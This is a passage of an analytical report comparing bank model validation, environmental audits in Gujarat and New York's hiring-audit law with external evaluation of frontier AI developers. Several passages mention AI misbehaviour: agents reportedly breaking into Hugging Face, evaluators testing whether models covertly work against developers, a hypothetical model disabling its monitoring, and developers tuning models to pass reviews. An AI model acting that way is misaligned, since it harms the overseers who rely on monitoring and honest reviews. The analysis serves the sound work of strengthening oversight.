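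The consultants' evidence is what they have seen with clients, and they give no sample or count of banks. Their firm also has an interest in the answer, since one of their proposals is that regulators should appoint independent auditors and consultants. Their only claim about results is that predictive models "failed across the board" in the pandemic after validators had approved all of them. A global shutdown would have broken most models built on ordinary years, however long anyone had spent checking them. It would be fairer to criticize validators for not warning what kinds of year the models couldn't handle, but the consultants don't show whether validators gave such warnings.

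Some of the problems they describe have nothing to do with time. They think heads of model risk want to make the bank look good, and would prefer people with no financial stake in the bank. *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, an opinion article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports similar complaints from unnamed executives. The executives say senior managers note warnings but rarely act urgently until a regulator steps in. Sometimes managers press validators until an awkward result looks more palatable, which the article calls "reverse-engineering comfort". Banks differ, however, and the executives named Barclays and JP Morgan as places where model risk teams felt their work counted for more.

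The article suggests that those teams offer automated testing and faster validation cycles to win the board's attention. A team that has promised speed will find it awkward to ask for a sixth week to finish a validation.

Surveys give some idea of how common the shortage is. American Banker's *Talent gap poses challenge as banks seek to validate their models*, from about 2021, describes a poll of 62 banks by the Risk Management Association (RMA), a trade body. Some 72 per cent named talent as a challenge in validation, and some banks used as many as 800 models. RMA (2024) later surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks, whose banks had an average of 175 quantitative models. At banks with more than $250 billion in assets, respondents reported an average of 115 internal validation staff and wanted 18 more, which puts them about 14 per cent below their ideal. The invented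 bank's 20 per cent shortage is therefore not a wild exaggeration. These surveys may overstate the problem, though, because few departments say they have enough staff.

A survey by ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, found the same complaint at banks of every size, though ProSight does not give the sample size. In the survey, 82 per cent of respondents said that a periodic review, which is lighter than a validation, can produce a new finding, and 68 per cent said that such reviews sometimes lead to a full revalidation. When asked about a model with a severe enough problem, 40 per cent said that their institution would stop using it until someone fixed the problem. Respondents were describing what their own banks do or would do, so their answers may be generous. But if the answers are even roughly right, validators' work changes something at plenty of banks, which is hard to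 reconcile with the idea that validation has become only a ritual.

Banks also buy many of their models from vendors who often won't explain how they work, a problem that extra time would not solve. In 2024, 3 per cent of RMA's respondents thought that vendors described the hidden parts of their models very well. In 2026, 2 per cent of ProSight's respondents said "very well or extremely well". ProSight gives 3 per cent as the figure from two years earlier, so the two surveys probably belong to one series and don't independently confirm each other. Almost half of ProSight's respondents said that at most a tenth of their vendors supplied evidence of independent validation.

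Validators who can't see inside a model can compare it with others, monitor its performance or restrict its use, and about 65 per cent of RMA's respondents do things of that kind. But these validators can't properly examine whether the model's design makes sense. In ProSight's survey, 96 per cent of banks had not ended a vendor relationship over such failings in three years. ProSight's explanation is that banks can find it too expensive to build the models themselves.

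Risk.net compared 44 banks in 2026. *Model Risk*, its page introducing the results, reports that some validation teams oversee 25 to 74 models, while one of the largest American banks has 2,500 to 4,999. It also reports that many banks have no written plan for the failure of a Tier 1 model, the most important kind. Validation before a model goes into use is strong, but when a model later breaches its limits, staff at some banks, including large ones, improvise. This is what one would expect if banks put more effort into approval, which produces a document on a known date, than into the years afterwards.

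In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, from the same series, banks complain that they spend scarce resources validating models of limited importance. This complicates the picture of overworked validators, because part of their backlog may be work that hardly needs doing.

Everyone who answers these surveys has something to gain. Validators benefit if people believe they are short of staff, and banks do if people believe regulators make them check too much. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, campaigned to scrap the 2011 guidance, which alarmed model risk managers at the same banks. Both sides describe an overloaded process, which is some reassurance, though they would do so for opposite reasons.

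### What official inspectors found

An inspector's finding that validations were overdue would be stronger evidence than a survey, but American examiners keep their findings about individual banks confidential, and published orders don't supply the missing evidence. According to Stout's *BSA/AML and Sanctions Model Risk Management*, a consultancy article, enforcement actions generally did not address model risk until January 2020, when M.Y. Safra Bank agreed to an order from the OCC. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *UK deposit takers 2026 priorities* asks banks to prioritize fixing known shortcomings in their model risk management, which suggests that shortcomings exist but does not measure them.

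The best official evidence of late validation concerns the Federal Reserve, which also relies on models. Its Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog, has twice examined how well the Fed follows its own advice.

The earlier inspection covered the models that estimate whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015) reports that about 85 people from around the Federal Reserve System validated these models in 2014 alongside their ordinary jobs. They had eight weeks for the initial review and three more to check the developers' responses to critical findings. The validation unit had already found that it allowed less time than large banks did. When developers changed a model late in the cycle, the reviewers could not validate the change.

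The inspectors also found that validation reports did not tell managers about the limitations reviewers had run into. This matters more than whether eight weeks is enough, which it may or may not be, because a manager who doesn't know what the reviewer had to leave out will be as reassured by a thin review as by a thorough one. The Fed's own validation unit had already raised the problem, and the Fed had decided in response to move to full-time validators.

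Seven years later, the Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model* (2022) covered a different group of models, which help supervisors spot smaller banks in trouble and decide how closely to examine them. Eleven were in use. Between December 2019 and July 2022, only two went through both required stages, a committee review and then an independent validation. The committee had reviewed two more but not the other seven, all of which were in use before the committee existed.

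The committee's members were volunteers with other jobs, and the pandemic took up much of their time in 2020. Validators could not start on a model until the committee had passed it on. The validators' managers said they had staff available, although committee members were less sure. If the managers were right, hiring more validators would have done little to shorten the queue, because the models were waiting for the committee. The committee's lists of models also left out the dates of planned validations, which made it hard to notice when one was late.

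Another team at the Fed still carried out outcomes analysis every quarter on the models whose validations were overdue, which makes a late validation less serious. Reviewers of AI risk reports can't fall back on such analysis for claims about catastrophe, so a missed or hurried review would matter more.

Backlogs can also form among supervisors. *The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up on Safety and* (Federal Reserve OIG, July 2026) reported that Fed staff were slow to finish confirming that large and foreign banks had fixed the problems supervisors had found.

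Reviews of the examiners themselves can also be superficial. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two American mortgage companies under federal control, use models to predict defaults, and examiners from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) check how the companies manage these models. In *FHFA Completed Examination Work Sufficient to Determine Whether the Enterprises’ Credit Default* (2023), the agency's inspector general (FHFA OIG) checked whether the examiners had done enough work on seven of the models. It counted the work as sufficient if the examiners had planned it, kept to its scope, completed it and documented it, but did not assess its quality. The examinations had some substance, since the examiners criticised the companies' practices, but the inspector general's favourable conclusion doesn't show how good the examinations were.

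European supervisors re-examined models that they had already approved. Banks use these models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, so a model that is too optimistic leaves a bank with too little capital. The European Central Bank's *Targeted Review of Internal Models*, published in April 2021, covers 200 investigations at 65 banks. The investigators made more than 5,800 findings and rated about 30 per cent of them as highly severe. They concluded that banks could generally keep using the models, but restricted many of them. The ECB expected the restrictions, together with model changes it approved during the review, to raise the banks' risk-weighted assets, which help determine their capital requirements, by about €275 billion, or 12 per cent for the models concerned.

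So serious faults had survived earlier checks by both banks and supervisors. The ECB also reviewed how 55 of the banks ran their credit risk models and made 45 findings of outright non-compliance. Fourteen concerned internal validation, more than any other subject. Banks often lacked suitable tests or thresholds, particularly for back-testing. The ECB attributes some of the 5,800 findings to earlier differences in how countries interpreted the rules. It did not investigate whether validators had been rushed, so its figures show that validation missed things or worked to the wrong standard, but not how much a shortage of time contributed.

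The same exercise is also evidence against dismissing standard tests. The ECB's teams used common techniques, standard data requests and a shared guide, and they found thousands of faults. Banks had developed many of the models before the first version of the guide existed, which probably helped, because developers had not had years to learn what the inspectors would look for. The ECB also assigned a great many people to the work. A standard test can work well the first time, but it is likely to become less effective as developers get used to it.

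### Sorting the queue

None of these sources compares validated models with unvalidated ones. They show that validators are busy and miss faults. But a rushed validator who catches half the faults a patient one would is still better than none, unless their approval creates false assurance, which the evidence from banks doesn't measure.

A backlog is therefore a reason to decide which models deserve the time. The invented bank's backlog grew because it treated all 1,000 models alike. Suppose it follows the pattern RMA's respondents described, splitting its inventory about evenly between high, moderate and low risk and revalidating those groups every two, three and five years. That requires roughly 167, 111 and 67 revalidations a year. Adding the 100 new models brings the total to about 444, which is within the validators' capacity of 480. The backlog stops growing, and the validators can again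 spend five weeks on each validation.

American regulators now encourage this kind of sorting. SR 26-2 lets a bank treat some models as immaterial and only list them, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that would make them material. About 30 per cent of the institutions in ProSight's survey left their lowest-risk models unvalidated before the guidance came out.

The EY consultants suggest stratified sampling, in which the bank divides its inventory into groups and validates a selection from each, spending more time on every model it picks. They also want validators to use checks that developers don't expect. These work well against the developer with 20 versions, who can't run an unknown test in advance, but they are harder on a developer who has spent months on a sound model and wants to know what standard it has to meet. A bank could publish what a model must achieve without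 revealing exactly how it will check.

Sorting models by risk is itself a risk judgement, and the people who know a model best usually have an interest in it getting less scrutiny. The rating can also go out of date. Staff might build a small tool to estimate losses on one loan product, and three years later the bank might be using it for a tenth of its lending while the inventory still lists it as low-risk. Sorting also gives the invented bank only temporary relief, because each year's 100 new models eventually add about 34 revalidations a year, and the bank had spare capacity for only 36.

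Sorting frees up validators' time, but it doesn't help a validator whose manager doesn't want to hear about serious problems.

### Do AI release schedules create the same pressure?

AI is already adding to validation backlogs at banks. Risk.net's study found that model risk teams were taking on more AI work without more resources. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that firms meeting with British regulators suggested that current ways of managing model risk may not be sustainable as AI systems multiply. In ProSight's survey, 59 per cent of respondents said their institutions kept AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. When asked about AI systems in a separate inventory, 42 per cent said they never validated them, so moving a system to such an inventory can shorten the backlog without the system being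 validated.

A company that builds frontier AI models has a handful of important models rather than thousands, so the size of the inventory, which causes most of the damage at the invented bank, is hardly a problem.

The deadlines look more like those in banking. Anthropic allows an external reviewer 30 days, less than the six weeks that the EY consultants considered hurried for a bank's higher-tier model, though the tasks differ and a reviewer who already knows the company starts with an advantage. If Google, Meta and OpenAI all published a risk report every three to six months, as Anthropic does, the four companies would produce between eight and sixteen reports a year. One organisation that reviewed all sixteen and took 30 days over each would need 480 days of reviewing a year, so it would have to run reviews in parallel, find more people or work faster. Other reviewers could share the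 work, but this kind of expertise is scarce, and banks have had trouble hiring model validators, whose profession is much older.

Sorting models into tiers would help less than it does at a bank, because a developer can't put its most capable models in a low tier. A reviewer has to choose among claims instead, as METR already does when it reviews single chapters. A reviewer with four weeks might reasonably spend three of them on the claim that looks weakest. Readers then need to know which claims the reviewer did not examine, which is information that managers did not get from the Fed's validation reports.

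Developers could also learn to build models to pass the review. The risk is greatest where the reviewer relies on standard tests with known pass marks. It is smaller where the reviewer judges the reasoning, as in one of Anthropic's full reviews, because developers have no fixed pass mark to try different arguments against. Even then, they can learn over several rounds which kinds of argument a particular reviewer tends to accept.

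The pressure on a bank's validators comes largely from business teams, which can't use a new model until validation is finished and so push for a quick answer. Anthropic's chief executive doesn't wait for the external reviewer's comments before approving a report, so nobody inside the company has much reason to hurry the reviewer. If the company moves external review ahead of the board's, as it hopes to, reviewers will have more influence over the decision, but the company will also have the same reason as a bank's business team to hurry them.

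## Who sets the scope, who pays and who may publish

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can produce an empty review if the company under review controls the conditions. The company may choose the reviewer, pay the fee and hold all the evidence, and the reviewer may hope to be invited back next year.

Such dependence can weaken a review at four points:

- whether it happens, since the company can decline to have one or replace a reviewer who was harsh last time;
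- what it covers, since the company can point the reviewer at work it already knows to be sound;
- what evidence the reviewer sees, including which staff they may talk to;
- what the public gets to read.

These losses multiply. Suppose the company's influence hides one in five of the remaining serious flaws at each of the four points. Even if the reviewer spots every flaw within reach, the public will hear about only 41 per cent of all the serious flaws (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

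An executive may limit interviews because the engineers are busy, and a lawyer may cut a paragraph because rivals would learn from it. Both decisions may be justified, but the public still learns less from the review.

Changing who pays auditors should improve audits if they are empty because auditors depend on the people they audit, but it shouldn't matter much if the emptiness is inherent in auditing. Economists ran roughly this test on audits of polluting factories in India.

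### The Gujarat experiment

The state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict because auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

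*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all called the audits unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking the measurements. The regulator assumed the reports were wrong and only skimmed them. These audits were almost completely hollow, but unlike the audits Power describes, they did not reassure the people involved.

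The economists worked with the board on all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed the arrangements there in four ways:

- the research team assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported;
- engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks (the economists called these visits back-checks);
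- in the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', with 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the economists also sent engineers to a sample of these plants. For particulate matter from boiler chimneys, these plants' auditors reported 7 per cent of readings over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would pass and still look plausible.

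| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditors | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new arrangements | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of ordinary audit readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit. The new arrangements cut such false reports by about 80 per cent, though the auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the central pool paid, so the improvement did not come from bringing in better auditors.

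Plants in the scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was indistinguishable from zero. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarge the estimate. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the economists capped the most extreme readings, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

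Because the four changes came as a package, nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered. But the economists did not randomise its timing, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the whole package.

The experiment counts against the idea that auditing is ceremonial by nature. Auditors in Gujarat had been reporting false figures, and they largely stopped when someone other than the plant owners chose them, paid them and checked their work. The board's powers probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at roughly a tenth of the plants, so a truthful reading could seriously harm an owner's business.

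An AI regulator could use back-checks for claims that a second team can retest, such as how often a monitor catches staged break-ins. It could not use them for the central claim about catastrophe, so nobody could pay a reviewer for getting that claim right. Random assignment would also be difficult because it needs a pool of qualified auditors. The Gujarat study used 42 audit firms in its first year, and far fewer organisations can assess a frontier AI developer.

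### New York's hiring law and the meaning of silence

Plants in Gujarat knew they were supposed to have an audit. New York City's law requiring AI audits leaves much more room for argument about who needs one.

Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software meets that test.

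For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers posted no audit, which does not prove that they broke the law. Some may not use such software. Others may use it but have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not apply to them. An employer might also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and stopped using the tool. Some may be ignoring the law. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell which explanation applies, and Wright and colleagues called this outcome "null compliance".

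The same discretion makes the good results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits that employers posted showed impact ratios above 0.8. This ratio is a tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often, so a tool that recommends 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women has a ratio of 0.9 for women. In American employment cases, people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but the posted audits would look much the same if half the tools were biased and the employers with bad results had not posted them.

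City officials did not do much better than the students. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its work. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, while the department had found one.

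The department had most trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants could rarely help, because people who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently, did little enforcement on its own initiative and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

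Better inspectors would help, but the city could also require every large employer to file a statement, including those that claim an exemption. An employer that filed nothing would then be breaking the law. Inspectors could compare the statements with the software the employers had bought.

### Who chooses the AI evaluators and who pays them

Frontier AI developers have mostly admitted evaluators by invitation. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Each developer chose its own evaluators. By mid-October Anthropic was working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

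Funding varies more. METR planned to use its own funds for its work at Anthropic and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. This removes the fee, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

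Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess whether they act as intended and test their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture's experience of deploying AI for businesses and governments informs its approach to safety. That experience also creates a conflict of interest, because Accenture will help to judge the safety of a product that it helps to sell. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group, for which Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude.

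Anthropic says pooled or government sources should fund such work in the long term. On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times reports that the signatories set out three minimum conditions. No frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with such companies, and it should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

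METR says it meets the condition about payment. Accenture appears to fail the one about other business. Ownership may also become an issue for Goodfire, which sells tools for studying how AI models work internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

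An evaluator can meet the condition about payment and still depend on the company it reviews. A plant in Gujarat could hire another auditor after a bad report, so an auditor's future income depended on the findings regardless of the contract's terms. A flat fee from an AI company creates the same pressure if the company decides who gets the next contract. Even an evaluator that covers its own costs, as METR does, may worry about losing access, which can be worth more to it than a fee.

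### What evaluators may see and publish

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes how Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact some passages, but the evaluators may object in public. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and employee-level access.

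OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each of its four evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has published its terms in some detail, and Mowshowitz quotes them.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The level of risk, incidents and the company's practices | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice |
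| Access | Six people with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | More limited than METR's | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic may require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public | Only with Anthropic's approval | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

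A company can limit a review by choosing its subject, even if the evaluator chooses the methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes earlier work of this kind, in which outside teams applied their own methods to a particular capability. Under the November agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but its assessment would not cover a problem that arose only in a smaller one.

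Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. OpenAI describes all of this work as a first phase focused on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. This phase probably won't cover whether a customer could get help with a biological weapon, so good results from all four evaluators would provide little evidence about that risk.

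The two companies differ more sharply in the access they give to staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so. METR's team must keep its work from other METR colleagues, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

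Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators appear to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR story, reports that Apollo may talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

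An engineer outside the approved list who thinks her team skipped an important test can contact Apollo, but OpenAI will find out before she has explained the problem. Apollo could ask OpenAI to approve her, and OpenAI says evaluators may make such requests and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen. But Altman had promised access like an employee's, and an employee can usually speak to a colleague without telling management first. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not kept that promise, though he welcomes its choice of evaluators and the work they will do.

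Even if the engineer gets to talk, Apollo cannot publish what she says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from test records. The case for this rule is reasonable, since employees can be mistaken and a company should have a chance to correct them. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say over evidence that doesn't appear in documents. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

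This is still an improvement on the terms evaluators accepted earlier in 2026. When METR prepared its report on several companies' internal AI agents in February and March, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page account of the findings while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own. The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

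So an evaluator can do useful work under restrictive terms. The public just has to take more of it on trust.

Evaluators have won better terms by bargaining. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open in the negotiations. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's agreement meets much of this. The right to question a redaction in public is especially valuable because it addresses a problem New York's students could not overcome, by letting a reader who finds nothing about a subject learn whether the evaluator had something to say about it.

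SecureBio doesn't yet have the right to publish without Anthropic's approval. METR has reviewed two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment and on automated research. In mid-October SecureBio was still reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It had published a pilot review of the corresponding material in the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards. Under the present terms, if no review of the August chapter appears, outsiders won't know whether SecureBio failed to finish the review or Anthropic refused to approve it.

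Anthropic gave METR more access even after METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the evidence in the risk report's February edition. Auditors in Gujarat who depended on the companies they audited had little reason to expect similar treatment. METR may have felt freer to criticise because it has a reputation to protect and does not depend on fees from Anthropic.

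### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on employees who feel free to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

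KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni gave a similar account publicly. He wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

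OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group. It denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety leadership, urging the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and let its researchers talk openly with outsiders. An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with those recommendations.

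The public evidence does not settle why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that OpenAI's brief statement is consistent with anything from a pretext for removing whistleblowers to misconduct that left the company no choice. OpenAI may have good legal reasons to say no more, and METR declined to comment to NPR. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull away from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, which counts in the company's favour.

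The effect on evaluation depends more on what the remaining employees believe than on who is right. An engineer who thinks she could lose her job for talking to METR will say less, even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for dismissing her colleagues. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Apollo's list of approved staff makes the rules clearer and should protect the people on it, but everyone else now knows that they must involve the company before raising a concern with Apollo.

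### Assurance levels and other proposed remedies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers of a review how much the reviewer took on trust, which would help them judge it. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines more of the organisation. At the fourth level, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

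Suppose an auditor is checking a claim that no model has tried to disable its monitoring. At a low level, the auditor might read a summary of the incident log that the company prepared. At a higher level, the auditor might search the log directly and interview the engineers who maintain it. At the highest level, the auditor would also need a way to show that nobody had removed entries. The same favourable conclusion can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust.

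In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called the first level the peak of existing practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They wanted the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon. Auditors would then have deeper access to private information, rely less on company statements and take a broader view of the company's risks. METR's arrangement at Anthropic has moved in that direction. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so no auditor can promise to detect a determined deception.

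The levels deal mainly with scope and evidence, so a developer could commission a thorough audit at the second level and still choose a sympathetic auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and developers to accept standard terms, which would make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor. They propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of confirming the company's, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

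Some of the people who wrote these proposals have a stake in the outcome, including employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later chose. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who runs a company that sells AI assurance, likewise calls for minimum qualifications and disclosure of conflicts. Her example of a firm that helps to design a developer's safety controls and later assesses them is troubling regardless of her commercial interest.

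Brundage and colleagues also want governments to create an "auditor of auditors", which could set standards and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that has overseen auditors of listed companies since the accounting reforms of 2002. The comparison should temper expectations, because those reforms strengthened supervision of auditors but left companies paying them. Congress also did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator had argued for it. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

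An AI version of the Gujarat scheme would go further. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an outside body would assign each one a qualified evaluator and send a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. A developer could no longer switch evaluators just because it disliked last year's findings. Assignment would worry developers more than payment, because an evaluator they had not chosen would see their most valuable secrets and might work at a rival's office next. The outside body could let developers reject an evaluator for a stated conflict of interest or security risk, and could publish the number of rejections. It would also have to find enough competent evaluators, and developers might wait a long time for one.

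## How much a favourable review should reassure

Even an evaluator the developer didn't choose or pay could publish a favourable review of a dangerous system. Readers therefore have to decide how much such a review should reassure them. The auditors Pentland observed relied on their own sense of comfort, but a reader can also calculate how much comfort a review justifies.

### What a pass is worth

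Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 AI systems, of which 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. The reviewer passes 98 per cent of the safe ones, or 882, but is bad at spotting danger and also passes 90 of the dangerous ones. Of the 972 systems that pass, 90 are dangerous, or about 9 per cent. Before the review, any given system had a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, so a pass barely changes that chance.

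A reader who believes that this reviewer passes only 20 of every 100 dangerous systems would expect 902 systems to pass, 20 of them dangerous. That reader would put the chance that a passing system is dangerous at about 2 per cent.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers:

chance of danger after a pass = (d × u) ÷ (d × u + (1 − d) × s)

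In the formula, d is the chance of danger before the review, u is the share of unsafe systems that pass, and s is the share of safe systems that pass. If u and s are equal, a pass leaves the chance of danger at d. A pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that unsafe systems are less likely to pass than safe ones.

| Share of unsafe systems that pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
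| 98% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

The length of the report and the hours the reviewer worked are not in the formula, so they matter only if they change how many unsafe systems pass.

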